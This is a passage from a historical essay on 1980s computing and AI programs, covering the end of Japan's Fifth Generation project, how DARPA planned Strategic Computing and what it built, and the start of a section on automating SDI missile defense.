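Ordinary computers had meanwhile become much faster. Hewitt blames the project's failure partly on this and partly on slow connections between processors, which reduced the benefit of having many of them. He also considers logic programs long-winded and inefficient, but this criticism deserves some caution because he had spent years developing a rival method, in which programs work by sending each other messages. Japanese manufacturers' refusal to turn the machines into products is stronger evidence,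 because their engineers had helped build them and the companies would have profited from a good product.

Japan achieved the kind of partial success that Feigenbaum and McCorduck had described, with sound engineering and several working machines, but it captured no market.

### The official verdict and the defense

ICOT declared that the project had "achieved its initial goal," by which it meant a fast parallel computer for processing knowledge and the software to program it. The 1981 goals had also included machines that could translate and take dictation, which ICOT did not mention in its declaration.

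The German computer scientist Wolfgang Bibel, an outside evaluator, praised the project in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project* (1992) for showing that logic could serve as a single framework for designing both machines and software. He credited parallel processing with getting the project to its target of 100 million inferences per second, and found it "nearly unbelievable" how much software the researchers had written in KL1 in about two and a half years. Bibel had lectured on logic programming at the 1981 conference and shared the project's basic outlook, but he was judging working demonstrations. Even Hewitt thinks ICOT was right to emphasize parallel computing.

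The project's defenders can also point to the people it trained, around 100 young engineers by Ishikawa's count. The Monitor's reporter found that most of the staff were in their twenties and thirties, which was unusual for a Japanese institute. The engineers gained experience in parallel programming when few people anywhere had it. Japan also spent less on the project than the United States spent on Strategic Computing.

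Asia Business Daily's *1980s Japan 5th Generation Computer Project* suggests that the project may have been too far ahead of its time, since modern data centers depend on parallel processors. JIPDEC's planners did foresee that computers would need many processors, and faster hardware turned out to matter as much as they believed. But they had chosen a kind of AI that matches facts to hand-written rules, while the chips that run today's AI do the arithmetic of learned models.

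## How DARPA planned and sold Strategic Computing, 1981–1983

In the summer of 1981, a few months before Japan announced its Fifth Generation project, a Defense Science Board panel ranked seventeen technologies that might improve American weapons about tenfold. Its chairman was George Heilmeier, the former DARPA director who had made AI researchers spell out their goals. According to Roland and Shiman, the panel put very fast military chips first, machine intelligence eighth and supercomputers ninth. The Pentagon's advisers already saw some promise in machine intelligence, but its eighth-place ranking hardly explains a billion-dollar program.

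Robert Kahn's ambitions explain more of Strategic Computing's origins. He had made a bigger budget his condition for taking over DARPA's computing office in 1979, and by 1982 he had $82 million a year. He wanted far more, because he thought microchips, parallel computing and AI were ready to produce results together. Manufacturers were learning to put up to 100,000 transistors on a chip, far more than designers knew how to use. Most fast computers still sent every instruction through one processor, and their speed was limited because parts packed too tightly would overheat. Using many processors in parallel could avoid that limit. The ILLIAC IV, a parallel machine that the University of Illinois had designed with DARPA's support, was the world's fastest computer until it shut down in 1981, but it had been expensive to build and hard to program. Kahn hoped that better chips and parallel designs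 would give AI programs the computing power they lacked.

Robert Cooper became DARPA's director in July 1981 and meant to stay exactly four years. He had worked at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center and then in private industry. At Goddard in 1977, he approved a new parallel computer in a week, but NASA did not receive it until 1983. Cooper thought too much of DARPA's computing money went to paper studies at universities. He asked his staff for new ideas and liked Kahn's as a way to push research into industry.

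The two men toured the country to test the idea. University researchers, who stood to receive much of the money, were enthusiastic, but companies showed little interest. "They had no vision," Cooper recalled. Roland and Shiman question this explanation because electronics companies were founding joint research ventures at the time. They suspect the companies disliked government red tape and wanted research that would lead to products within three to five years.

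The companies would have to turn the technology into products, and their reluctance was evidence against Kahn's belief that it was nearly ready. But the evidence was weak, because companies often neglect research that would partly benefit their competitors. Cooper concluded that the government would have to act first.

### Kahn's first draft, September 1982

Kahn proposed a six-year program that would start at $15 million or $30 million a year and grow to $225 million in its final year, nearly three times his office's entire 1982 budget. The program would cost between $648 million and $730 million in total, on top of what DARPA already spent on computing.

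Kahn's draft covered chips, supercomputers and AI. He divided the AI work into sixteen "generic applications," including understanding speech, interpreting images and planning. These were general-purpose programs that DARPA could later adapt to a cockpit or a command post. He sorted them by how ready he thought they were, and wanted to start with the easiest and add the harder ones over the following years. Uses designed for a particular military customer would mostly come afterward, and he expected only one or two of these military uses to make real headway within the six years.

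Kahn justified the spending by pointing to Japan. He wrote that the Japanese planned to spend five times as much as the United States on general AI technology. He called AI "the last bastion of U.S. leadership in the computer field."

Cooper did not consider the Fifth Generation project a major threat. He thought the Japanese mainly wanted machines that could translate between Japanese and Western languages. The project was nonetheless what Roland and Shiman call a "potent political lever" for getting new money out of Congress.

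### Research goals or delivery dates

The draft did not satisfy Cooper. He could not tell from it what a $700 million program would buy that a $600 million one would not. He also wanted to know how anyone would recognize success.

Kahn wanted steady support for good researchers, who would choose their next steps based on what they had just learned. He expected military uses but would not put dates on them. Some of his colleagues suspected Cooper of forcing NASA's methods on DARPA. NASA had planned the moon landing by working backward from the goal to a schedule of steps, each with a deadline. Apollo's engineers were largely applying known methods, but nobody knew how to make a machine see, so researchers who had to promise a date for a result like that could only guess or promise something easy.

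There was also a strong argument for Cooper's demand. If researchers alone decide whether they are making progress, an official has no good way to tell a project that is succeeding slowly from one that will fail, and weak projects can go on for years. DARPA had funded AI in much this way in the 1960s, and Heilmeier had spent much of his time as director trying to change that.

Neither man was arguing that machine intelligence was far away. They disagreed about how precisely anyone could predict its arrival.

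### The pyramid and the timeline, May 1983

Kahn's second draft partly met Cooper's demands. It described a ten-year program in two phases, the first costing $689 million. Of that, $130.5 million, or 19 percent, would go to military applications: a computerized assistant for pilots, a system to help commanders manage a battle, and an unmanned underwater vehicle. Universities would get only 25 to 30 percent of the program's money, and most of the rest would go to industry. The draft also presented the Soviet Union, instead of Japan, as the rival.

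In 1983, computers that processed signals from radar and similar sensors could perform 10 million to 50 million operations a second. Kahn promised a billion by 1986 and a trillion by 1990. He also promised that machines for logical inference, the kind Japan was building, would go from 10,000 inferences a second to 100 million by 1990. He set no dates for some targets, such as a computer that could understand 10,000 spoken words in an office and 500 in a noisy cockpit, and recognize military equipment a mile away with 90 percent accuracy.

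Two diagrams on neighboring pages summarized the program. One was a pyramid, an early version of what became the program's emblem. It had chips at the base, then new computer designs, then AI, then military applications. Kahn put his own goals at the top: a new class of "super intelligent" computers and a strong technology base in industry. The other diagram was a timeline that showed work moving from definition through experiments and tests to a demonstration, and then to a customer. Charles Buffalano, who later became Cooper's deputy, drew up the timeline with Kahn and Craig Fields, another DARPA official.

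Computer scientists could read the pyramid as a plan for years of basic research that would eventually produce useful technology, while members of Congress could read the timeline as a delivery schedule. Roland and Shiman argue that these were two incompatible programs. An agency can follow either plan, but its managers have to know which one they are following when a research result is late or leads in an unexpected direction.

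### A plan led by applications, October 1983

Cooper still thought Kahn could not sell the program. When Kahn went into the hospital for surgery in September 1983, Cooper gave the job of rewriting the plan to Lynn Conway, a specialist in chip design whom DARPA had just recruited from Xerox's research center in Palo Alto. Conway treated the job as a "clear and reset" and took a small team to a contractor's offices about ten miles away to write the plan from scratch. Kahn came back to a document he found "punchy" and "inflammatory." He agreed to supply its milestones on the condition that the plan carry no author's name, and he asked experts around the country what their fields could achieve in five or ten years with enough money.

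The milestones came largely from people who hoped to receive the program's funding. Kahn had told them to be ambitious but not to promise the impossible. They probably knew the state of the research as well as anyone, but they also stood to gain from optimistic milestones.

DARPA's plan of October 28, 1983 began with military need, and its first example was an automatic aircraft-tracking radar that had failed in a recent war. Enemy pilots, who had the same model of radar, approached in groups of four and then split off in four directions. The radar kept aiming at the middle of the group until it had lost all four planes. Programmers at home wrote a fix, but getting it to the front took several days. DARPA's planners wanted computers that could adapt to such surprises in the field. The example shows why inflexible software is dangerous, but it gives no reason to think that an expert system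 would have done better, since somebody would still have had to write a rule for the new tactic.

The planners chose one application for each of the three services. The Army would get a land vehicle that could scout on its own. The Air Force would get a "pilot's associate" that would monitor the aircraft's systems, take over routine tasks and talk with the pilot over cockpit noise of up to 115 decibels. The Navy would get a battle management system that would estimate what an enemy fleet intended, simulate possible responses and draft orders. The Navy system would need about 20,000 rules and 10 billion instructions a second.

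Of the sixteen AI topics in Kahn's first draft, four remained: vision, speech, natural language and expert systems. Each had dated goals, including these for vision and speech:

| Fiscal year | Vision | Speech |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Recognize simple terrain and crude objects | 100 words from one known speaker in severe noise |
| 1988 | Match landmarks to a map in simple terrain | Sentences from a 1,000-word vocabulary in low noise, adapting to the speaker |
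| 1989 | | Connected speech from any speaker in severe noise, with 200 words |
| 1990 | Recognize landmarks and obstacles in complex terrain | |
| 1992 | Carry out reconnaissance in changing surroundings | Sentences from any speaker in moderate noise, with 10,000 words |

Under the plan, the applications were supposed to "pull" the technology along. They would determine what the AI programs had to do, those programs would determine the design of the computers, and the computers would determine the chips.

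The way DARPA chose the three applications suggests the opposite. Clinton Kelly, a DARPA manager, helped outline all of them. According to Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, they reflected what Kelly and others expected Kahn's technology base to produce, as well as what might interest the services. The planned vehicle was a submarine in May and a truck in October, when the planners noted that a submarine might still prove the better choice. Either vehicle would have needed the same four fields of AI, so DARPA could change the weapon, as it had changed the rival, without changing the research.

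The budget also changed less than the case made for the program. The planners asked for $50 million in fiscal 1984, $95 million in 1985 and $150 million in 1986, and estimated about $600 million for the first five years. Military applications would receive $48 million of the $295 million for the first three years, or 16 percent, a slightly smaller share than in the first phase of Kahn's May draft. The planners expected spending on applications to rise quickly in the late 1980s, but for the first few years Kahn would get largely the program he had wanted, described in a way that suited Cooper.

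Under the compromise, engineers had to start designing the vehicle years before the computers it needed would exist. One late research project could stop them if they relied on the promised computers, but using computers already on the market would mean the vehicle did not drive advances in computing. DARPA had acknowledged in an earlier version of the plan, from July 1983, that success would depend on "technological breakthroughs," which nobody can schedule.

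### How much faster the vehicle's computers had to be

The scout vehicle best shows how fast the planners expected progress to be, because they worked out its requirements in some detail. It was to travel up to 50 kilometers cross-country at up to 60 kilometers an hour, plan its own route, avoid obstacles, find its position from landmarks and report what it saw.

Route planning and navigation would take an expert system that fired 7,000 rules a second, 70 to 140 times as fast as existing ones.

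Vision was much harder. The planners estimated that it would take 10 billion to 100 billion instructions a second, while the most powerful conventional computers managed 30 million to 40 million. The required gain follows from dividing one range by the other:

- smallest gain: 10 billion ÷ 40 million = 250 times
- largest gain: 100 billion ÷ 30 million = about 3,300 times

Computer speed had to double roughly 8 to 12 times to meet the vehicle's needs, since eight doublings multiply speed by 256 and twelve multiply it by 4,096. If speed doubled every 18 to 24 months, a common rule of thumb for progress in chips, that would take 12 to 23 years, and the vehicle's computer would arrive between 1995 and 2006. To meet DARPA's last milestone for vision, in fiscal 1992, speed would have to double every 9 to 14 months.

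The planners expected even slower progress from conventional computers than this rule of thumb implies. They thought single-processor machines would improve by at most 20 to 30 percent a year. At that rate, the vehicle would be 21 to 44 years away.

They expected parallel machines to beat the trend because adding processors increases a machine's total speed without making any one processor faster. A thousand processors, each carrying out 30 million to 40 million instructions a second, can together carry out 30 billion to 40 billion, well within the range the vehicle needed. DARPA aimed to build machines of that size. Even if the processors spent half their time waiting for one another, the total would exceed 10 billion. Specialized designs could increase performance further, since machines built for certain kinds of mathematical problems already outperformed general computers of similar price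 on those problems by 10 to 100 times.

This reasoning was sound but incomplete. The early stages of vision suit parallel machines well, because a computer can cut an image into patches and have a different processor look for edges in each. Reasoning is harder to divide because each step may depend on the last. Kahn had explained in his May draft that a programmer can split up a numerical calculation before it starts, but must split up a reasoning task while it is running. As processors are added, the part that cannot be divided soon takes up most of the running time. If 5 percent of a job has to run in sequence, no number of processors can make the whole job more than 20 times as fast.

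The computer also had to fit inside the vehicle. The planners allowed it 6 to 15 cubic feet, 200 to 500 pounds and less than a kilowatt of power, which was at least 10 times less than existing machines needed and perhaps 10,000 times less. A thousand of the most powerful computers of 1983 would have filled a large building, so the plan depended on parallel computers and much denser chips becoming available at the same time.

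The estimates were rough. Elsewhere, the plan put the long-range need for vehicle vision at a trillion operations a second, 10 to 100 times the figure in its description of the vehicle. It based such numbers on laboratory experiments, including one with a cart that steered itself along corridors, stopping after every meter while a computer analyzed the scene for 15 minutes. Moving the cart at walking pace would have required a computer about a thousand times as fast. Moving it at 60 kilometers an hour would have required one 15,000 times as fast, even in a corridor, which is far simpler than open country.

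The cart proved that researchers needed faster computers, but not that faster computers would be enough. A program that mistakes a shadow for a ditch will still do so on a faster machine. The planners knew this in principle, and listed shadows and partly hidden objects among the problems that vision researchers still had to solve. But they could only quantify the extra speed they needed, not the new ideas.

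### Three audiences

Computer researchers were the easiest to persuade, because DARPA was offering new money and taking nothing from existing projects. Cooper, Kahn and Conway's pitch to them stressed the technology base first, then Japan, and military products last. Trade journalists called the program "remarkably ambitious" and its technical challenges "staggering." The researchers seem to have worried less about exaggerated promises than about the usual few universities getting all the contracts. Cooper assured them he would insist on competitive bidding.

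Some critics objected to the program's purpose. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a group formed over fears of nuclear war, warned that DARPA was paying for "killer robots." Its members doubted that any software could be trusted to tell soldiers from civilians, and some suspected a link to the missile defense effort that President Reagan had announced in March 1983. The warning about killer robots was a fair reading of DARPA's plan, whose introduction mentioned autonomous vehicles that could attack as well as scout. DARPA's description of the scout vehicle also mentioned weapons delivery as one possible mission for such machines. The critics argued that AI was too unreliable for such work, so they were more skeptical of machine intelligence than the officials they opposed. Roland and Shiman report that the critics' opposition improved the program's standing in the Pentagon.

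Cooper had the support of his superior, Richard DeLauer. The timing also helped, because Reagan's defense budget was growing quickly and the administration wanted technology that the Soviet Union could not soon match. DARPA's small budget posed little threat to the armed services, and the program included an application for each of them, though it had been planned without asking them very carefully what they needed.

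Cooper told Congress in June 1983 that existing supercomputers would not meet the military's needs. He said they were good at scientific arithmetic, for which the armed forces had little use, whereas DARPA wanted machines that could reason with symbols. The plan also raised the prospect of commercial rewards as large as those that followed the transistor's replacement of the vacuum tube. Conway had copies of the plan bound in hard covers.

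The dated milestones probably won few votes. In April 1983, six months before DARPA finished the plan, the House aide Anthony Battista had already pressed Cooper to spend more because of Japan. DARPA's good reputation also helped. Few members of Congress could say exactly what the agency funded, but most seemed to believe that its risk-taking produced good results.

Congress approved Strategic Computing in the defense appropriations act for fiscal 1984, which became law less than six weeks after the date on the plan. The act covered only the first year, for which DARPA had requested $50 million. The rest of the $600 million was an estimate that Cooper and his successors would have to defend using the published milestones.

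## What Strategic Computing bought and built, 1984–1989

By the end of 1985, DARPA had spent more than $100 million on Strategic Computing and was supporting 92 projects at 60 universities, companies and government laboratories, according to Roland and Shiman. Cooper, Kahn and Conway had left the agency, but their published milestones remained. The first public test took place on a road outside Denver.

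### The Autonomous Land Vehicle

In August 1984 DARPA gave the aerospace company Martin Marietta a contract worth $10.6 million over 42 months to build the Army's scout, the Autonomous Land Vehicle (ALV). Clinton Kelly, who ran the program, had asked computer vision researchers what they could achieve and by when. He thought their answers were too cautious and "sort of added twenty percent." They objected, and he settled for an easier schedule that they still considered too hard.

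DARPA soon added a demonstration in May 1985, six months before the first one it had planned. Martin Marietta's engineers had no time for experimental parts, so they bought most of what they needed off the shelf. They built an eight-wheeled fiberglass box ten feet high, with a color video camera at the front. The University of Maryland supplied the software for finding the road, and the system worked in four steps:

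1. An image processor combined the camera's red, green and blue pictures to bring out the road.
2. A program traced the road's two edges, calculated points along its center and plotted them in three dimensions.
3. A second program compared these points with the previous set. If they looked unreliable, it substituted stored data about the road.
4. The steering software compared the planned path with the vehicle's position, which it got from a gyroscopic compass and odometers, and corrected the course.

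In the May demonstration the ALV covered 1,016 meters in 1,060 seconds, slower than most people walk. It steered by camera for 870 meters and used stored data for the rest, as the rules allowed. For the next test, in November 1985, the engineers added a laser scanner that measured distances to the ground and objects ahead, which helped the software locate the road's surface and edges. The new course required speeds of up to 10 kilometers an hour on straight stretches and 3 on a sharp curve. In November 1987 the ALV averaged 14 kilometers an hour, reached 20, and steered around plastic trash cans at up to 8. Earlier that year, in the summer, it used software from Hughes to cross open country on a route it calculated from a digital map, avoiding gullies, bushes and rocks.

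The average speed on the road had risen fourfold in two and a half years, but the vision system never became reliable. The same software could work one day and fail the next. A program that traces edges looks for lines where the picture changes abruptly, and a tree's shadow makes such a line. The low autumn sun glittered on polished pebbles in the pavement, trucks tracked dirt onto the road, and repair crews left patches of new asphalt.

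Maryland's researchers wrote several programs for different kinds of road. One assumed that the ground was flat, which made it fast but inaccurate on slopes. Another handled hills but failed on curves. A third handled both but ran too slowly on the vehicle's computers, which was the only one of these problems that a faster computer would have solved.

DARPA had also meant the ALV to be a test bed for vision researchers at about a dozen institutions, but they rarely got to use it. Kelly invited reporters to the demonstrations, and a public failure could have hurt the whole program in Congress, so Martin Marietta spent its time rehearsing. It ran more than 400 tests in the two months before the June 1986 demonstration. Its computers did not use Unix, the operating system most academics wrote for, and had no link to the ARPANET, DARPA's research network.

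A review panel visited the site the day after the successful demonstration of November 1987. One member, Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon, called the program "too much demo-driven" and complained that Martin Marietta spent much of its effort "shopping" for existing techniques. Kanade's university had a competing vehicle, but DARPA evidently agreed with him. It dropped the milestones and in April 1988 canceled the program, whose first phase had cost more than $13 million. The Army had never asked for a robot scout and did not defend the program. One officer pointed out that a huge, slow, white vehicle would be an easy target.

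### Carnegie Mellon's slower van

Ronald Ohlander, who managed DARPA's AI research, expected the demonstrations to crowd out experiments, so he paid for a cheaper vehicle at Carnegie Mellon. The university's researchers began with a six-wheeled robot called Terregator, which they ran in a park near campus. Their software had trouble with gray asphalt and sometimes classified tree trunks as roads, so they marked the pavement with masking tape. They then converted a Chevrolet van into Navlab, which had room for computers and graduate students. The university had offered to build as many as five vans, but budget cuts in 1986 left it with one.

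In early tests Navlab moved at ten centimeters a second, about a tenth of the ALV's speed in its first demonstration. With no reporters watching, the researchers could try methods that might fail. They also sent Martin Marietta a path planner and a program for detecting obstacles.

Navlab continued after the ALV ended, and its successor in the 1990s, an Army utility vehicle, drove at up to 62 miles an hour on a highway. It used neural networks, which learn from examples. DARPA's planners had discounted that approach in Strategic Computing and expected too much of hand-written programs.

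### Pilot's Associate

In February 1986 DARPA chose two teams to build the Air Force's electronic copilot. Lockheed's team received $13.2 million and McDonnell's $8.8 million. Both companies agreed to pay half the cost because they hoped the work would help them win the contract for the next fighter. The design called for five expert systems, which would plan the mission, check the aircraft's equipment, assess threats, suggest tactics and communicate with the pilot.

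Lockheed demonstrated its version in a cockpit simulator in March 1988. The software dealt with a stuck fuel valve, replanned the mission, advised the pilot on evasive action and released flares. But it needed 180 minutes of computing for a 30-minute flight. The Good Science Project does not count this as a delay, since much of the software was not yet running on the fastest computers available and it was reasonable to expect better hardware to make it six times faster.

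Coordinating the expert systems was harder. Each had its own objective, so they sometimes gave the pilot conflicting advice. Lockheed's engineers responded with a "plan and goal graph," which helped the software infer what the pilot was trying to do and adjust its advice accordingly. A second demonstration, in November 1989, showed that the system could reason from imperfect sensor data, but it could not reliably recognize certain maneuvers or predict where the aircraft would end up after them.

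The program wound down around 1991 without putting the system into ordinary cockpits. Sheila Banks and Carl Lizza, the Air Force officers in charge of it, wrote that year that it "often needed nonexistent technology." They considered this useful because it had shown researchers which problems to work on. That is a fair defense of an experiment, but their admission also confirms that DARPA had promised a product in 1983 without knowing how to build some of its essential parts.

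### What reached the Navy and the Army

DARPA planned five expert systems for the headquarters of the Pacific Fleet at Pearl Harbor. It set up a test room near the operations center and fed it the same incoming data. Officers tried each version under working conditions and told the programmers what to fix. The first system, FRESH, tracked which ships were ready for duty and helped assign them. By 1987 it could do in 90 minutes what had taken the staff 15 hours, and the fleet used it routinely. Officers could question it in ordinary English through a language program from the research company Bolt, Beranek and Newman (BBN), which recognized about 5,000 words, including naval terms.

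In its 1983 plan, DARPA had promised a system that would estimate what an enemy fleet intended. FRESH succeeded at a much easier job, because ships' readiness was already recorded and the rules for assigning ships already existed. Work on a system to compare American and enemy forces began only in August 1987. Work on the other three systems, which would simulate campaigns, write operational plans and develop strategy, did not begin until 1988.

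Carnegie Mellon built a separate system to warn the staff of an aircraft carrier about threats. The *Carl Vinson* carried it on a six-month deployment in 1986, and the Navy found it useful even though it could not keep up with events. The researchers had no security clearances, so they developed it with made-up data. Twice a year they gave a new version to a Navy laboratory, which added the real data and removed it before sending the system back.

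After the original plan, DARPA added an Army counterpart intended to cut the time a corps staff needed to prepare a battle plan from three days to two hours. The 9th Infantry Division at Fort Lewis, Washington, gave an early prototype enthusiastic reviews, though these are weaker evidence than the Navy's measured savings. Unlike the ALV, these projects had military customers who wanted and helped shape them.

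### Cheap chips from MOSIS

One of Strategic Computing's best investments did not depend on any forecast about machine intelligence. The program partly funded MOSIS, a service that made small batches of chips for researchers and had opened in January 1981 at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute.

A production run at a chip factory cost $50,000 to $60,000, far too much for a student with an untested design. MOSIS put designs from many people on the same silicon wafer and divided the cost. Designers followed rules developed by Conway and Carver Mead of the California Institute of Technology that gave every dimension as a multiple of one unit, λ. Two neighboring metal strips, for example, had to be at least 3λ apart. When factories learned to make finer features, λ shrank and the same design still worked.

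Researchers sent in their designs over the ARPANET. The institute arranged them on a wafer, hired a factory to make the chips and delivered them. By 1989 this took about eight weeks, and a small chip cost around $258. The institute could not fully test such complicated devices, so it made extra copies of each design. If 40 percent of the copies were likely to be defective, it made three, which gave a 94 percent chance that at least one would work (1 − 0.4³).

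MOSIS handled 258 projects in 1981 and 1,880 in 1989. Its users included the Stanford researchers whose graphics chip led to the founding of Silicon Graphics, and the Berkeley group whose processor designs Sun Microsystems adopted for its workstations. The service cost about $9 million in one twelve-month period in 1987–88. Its funding did not depend on machines being able to reason by 1993. Chip companies objected that the government was subsidizing possible competitors, and some of the professors who used the service did fit that description.

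### Lisp machines

DARPA did less well when it bought finished computers. In the early 1980s, AI researchers wanted Lisp machines, which had circuits designed to run Lisp, the main programming language for AI. In March 1984 DARPA authorized buying 30 from Symbolics for $2.76 million, about $92,000 each after a discount of roughly 35 percent. By the end of 1985 it had spent more than $8 million on over 100 machines.

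By early 1986 the same researchers were asking for ordinary workstations instead of Lisp machines, which cost three to four times as much. The workstations could run Lisp well enough, and DARPA had 45 from Sun on order by June. One maker of Lisp machines failed in 1987, and another, Symbolics, filed for bankruptcy in 1993.

Ohlander defended DARPA by saying it had bought what researchers asked for. Roland and Shiman reply that this is the problem, because the agency and its researchers listened mostly to one another and missed what was happening in the commercial market. DARPA's computer scientists had made the same mistake about personal computers. The Good Science Project adds that MOSIS carried less risk because it paid for time in other people's factories and could switch to new ones, whereas DARPA owned the Lisp machines.

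The loss was modest, and the purchases let researchers start work sooner. DARPA also used its buying power to get manufacturers to support a common version of Lisp, which made it easier for laboratories to share programs.

### The Connection Machine and its rivals

Stephen Squires, who came to DARPA from the National Security Agency in 1983, ran the program to build parallel computers. He had studied the ILLIAC IV, an expensive earlier parallel computer, and concluded that its designers had used too many untested parts at once. He wanted each project to use as few new technologies as possible, preferably one, and he spread the money over many designs.

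The best known was the Connection Machine, which Danny Hillis had designed as a graduate student at MIT. In an ordinary computer, data travel between the memory and a single processor, and the trip often takes longer than the calculation. Hillis divided the memory into about 64,000 pieces and gave each its own very simple processor. All the processors carried out the same instruction at the same time on different data. To smooth a picture, for example, each processor could hold one dot and average its brightness with that of the neighboring dots, so smoothing the whole picture took about as long as smoothing one dot.

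DARPA paid Hillis's company, Thinking Machines, $3 million for a prototype with 16,000 processors. The company finished it in May 1985, six weeks early, and had the full-size machine ready by the end of the year. By 1988 the second model could sustain 2 to 10 billion arithmetic operations a second on large problems. DARPA's plan had asked for 1 billion by 1989.

Hillis had wanted a computer for AI, but scientists used his Connection Machine for problems such as the flow of fluids. It was hard to program for many tasks, and a number of machines seem to have sat idle. It could not have driven the scout vehicle either, because its cabinet took up more than 100 cubic feet and the planners had allowed 6 to 15. Businesses bought only about a tenth of the machines sold. In 1994, with the Cold War over and larger companies selling parallel computers, Thinking Machines filed for bankruptcy.

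Carnegie Mellon's Warp passed data down a row of processors, each of which did one step of the work. General Electric manufactured it, and Intel later put each processor on a single chip. The ALV received a Warp in 1987. BBN's Monarch, which the company abandoned in 1989, broke Squires's rule about new technology. It needed custom processors, switches, memory controllers and circuit boards, as well as chips with finer features than MOSIS could yet make.

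Squires's approach still looks good beside that of his former employer, the National Security Agency, which set out at nearly the same time to build one supercomputer a thousand times as fast as a Cray. Requirements and contracts took so long that advances in technology made the plans outdated, and the agency canceled the project in 1988 before construction began.

### Why the generic expert system failed

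All three military applications needed expert systems, and writing their rules took a lot of labor. MYCIN, a medical diagnosis program, had required about twenty person-years for 475 rules. At that rate, the 20,000 rules planned for the Navy's battle management system would have taken more than 800 person-years.

DARPA wanted a generic expert system that had reasoning procedures but no subject knowledge, so that any project could add its own rules instead of starting from scratch. This seemed realistic because researchers had already removed the medical knowledge from MYCIN and used the rest for other subjects.

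In 1984 DARPA hired two young California companies, Teknowledge for $1.8 million and IntelliCorp for $1.3 million, to combine abilities that researchers had previously built separately, such as reasoning from uncertain facts, planning and explaining conclusions. Edward Feigenbaum, who co-wrote *The Fifth Generation*, had helped launch both companies. Teknowledge's product came late and fell short of its goals, although the Navy and the Pilot's Associate teams got some use out of it. IntelliCorp's research leader left in October 1987, and the remaining staff each worked on one part without making the parts fit together.

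Money was one reason. Jack Schwartz, who took over DARPA's computing office in September 1987, told both companies not to expect further support for these tools after their current contracts. He also argued in an essay that year that expert systems worked because of clever programming for one narrow subject, and that AI had found no general principles that would carry over to others. The commercial successes fit this view. Digital Equipment Corporation estimated that it saved $40 million a year with an expert system that only configured its computers.

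Feigenbaum had long held, based on his own research, that an expert system's success depended mainly on the amount and quality of its knowledge. If so, a generic system left each project to supply the knowledge, which was the harder part. Frederick Hayes-Roth, who led the work at Teknowledge and had good reason to blame the lost funding, wrote in 1993 that the expert systems of the day had "no hope of producing a robust and general human-like intelligence."

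### Why the layers never joined

DARPA began some of the applications at the top of its pyramid before the research meant to support them. Martin Marietta had its contract for the Autonomous Land Vehicle (ALV) in August 1984. The researchers who were to supply the ALV's vision technology received their contracts between January 1985 and 1986, some of them after the vehicle's first demonstration. By then the engineers had chosen their equipment, and each new deadline gave them another reason not to replace it with something untested.

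Delays in the lower layers also held up the layers above them. MOSIS had planned to offer chips with much finer features in 1983 but did not offer them until 1988, which contributed to Monarch's failure. Five DARPA offices ran parts of the program, and nobody had clear authority over all of it.

As a remedy, Ohlander proposed in 1985 that one contractor in each field of AI combine everyone's work into a single system and pass it to the military projects about every two years. DARPA never formally adopted the plan, though its managers tried to follow it. Carnegie Mellon had this job for vision and soon found it easier to write its own software, because programs from other laboratories rarely worked outdoors.

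The technology did sometimes reach the military applications at the top of the program's pyramid. Carnegie Mellon's Warp team helped Martin Marietta get the computer running, and officers at Pearl Harbor used BBN's language program daily. In both cases the people who had made a component worked directly with the people who needed it. Cooper had expected military applications to drive the research. Pilot's Associate partly bears him out, since researchers learned from it what was missing, but to meet the ALV's deadlines, engineers mostly turned to products they could already buy.

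### Speech recognition and the final score

Speech recognition came closest to what the planners had imagined. In January 1986 Carnegie Mellon demonstrated a system that recognized 250 words from any speaker. By 1987 it could recognize 1,000 words with 95 percent accuracy, though processing took ten times as long as the speech itself. Texas Instruments built a 200-word system that pilots tested in F-16 fighters.

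Much of this progress came from statistics. Researchers' programs estimated which speech sounds had most likely produced a recorded signal, then used records of word order to choose between words that sound alike. After "turn," for instance, "right" is much more common than "write." This meant researchers didn't have to write a rule for each case. The planners had considered expert systems central to machine intelligence, but programs that relied on examples came closer to meeting their targets.

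| 1983 target | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Scout vehicle crosses up to 50 km of open country at up to 60 km/h | 20 km/h on a road in 1987; Navlab's successor later reached 62 mph, but on a highway | Missed |
| Computer vision good enough for reconnaissance in changing surroundings by the early 1990s | DARPA had dropped the goal by 1987 | Missed |
| Speech: 1,000 words in low noise by 1988 | 1,000 words at 95 percent accuracy in 1987, but slower than speech | Met |
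| Speech: 10,000 words from any speaker in moderate noise by 1992 | Systems running by the end of the program, according to Roland and Shiman | Met |
| Language programs that can answer officers' questions | In use at Pearl Harbor from 1986 with about 5,000 words | Met |
| Cooperating expert systems with 30,000 rules, firing 12,000 a second | Smaller systems, custom-made for each project | Missed |
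| Electronic copilot for combat aircraft | Worked in a simulator at one-sixth of the necessary speed in 1988; ended around 1991 | Missed |
| Navy system that estimates enemy intentions, simulates responses and drafts orders | Routine tracking and assignment of ships by 1987 | Missed, though a narrower system succeeded |
| 1 billion arithmetic operations a second by 1989 | 2 billion to 10 billion on the Connection Machine in 1988 | Met |
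| 1 trillion arithmetic operations a second by 1992 | Thinking Machines pursued this speed until it failed in 1994 | Met later elsewhere; a single graphics chip can now do it |
| Vehicle computer with 10 billion to 100 billion instructions a second in 6 to 15 cubic feet | The Connection Machine approached the lower speed but took up more than 100 cubic feet | Met later elsewhere; an ordinary laptop can now do it |

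## Automating missile defense, 1983–1987

On March 23, 1983, President Reagan called for a missile defense and asked scientists to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete." The resulting research program, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called "Star Wars," studied lasers, interceptor rockets and satellites, all of which needed software to direct them. Unlike Martin Marietta's scout vehicle, which engineers could rehearse with hundreds of times before a demonstration, the defense would have to work the first time anyone used it, because nobody could stage a full nuclear attack as a test.

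### Minutes to find and hit thousands of targets

A long-range missile's engines burn for only a few minutes, and during this boost phase the missile is hot, fragile and easy to find. It then releases about ten warheads, perhaps with decoys, which coast through space for 20 to 30 minutes. The final chance to stop them, as they fall through the atmosphere, may last 40 seconds. These figures come from the Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985* (1985), a report by a panel that advised the Pentagon's SDI office on computing.

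In that time the defense would have to calculate each missile's path, tell warheads from decoys, assign weapons to targets, check which shots had worked and fire again at whatever survived. Even a modest first version would have to track hundreds of thousands of objects and attack thousands of them "with little or no human intervention," according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *SDI* (1988), a study for Congress. People would decide when to activate the system, and computers would then choose the targets and weapons.

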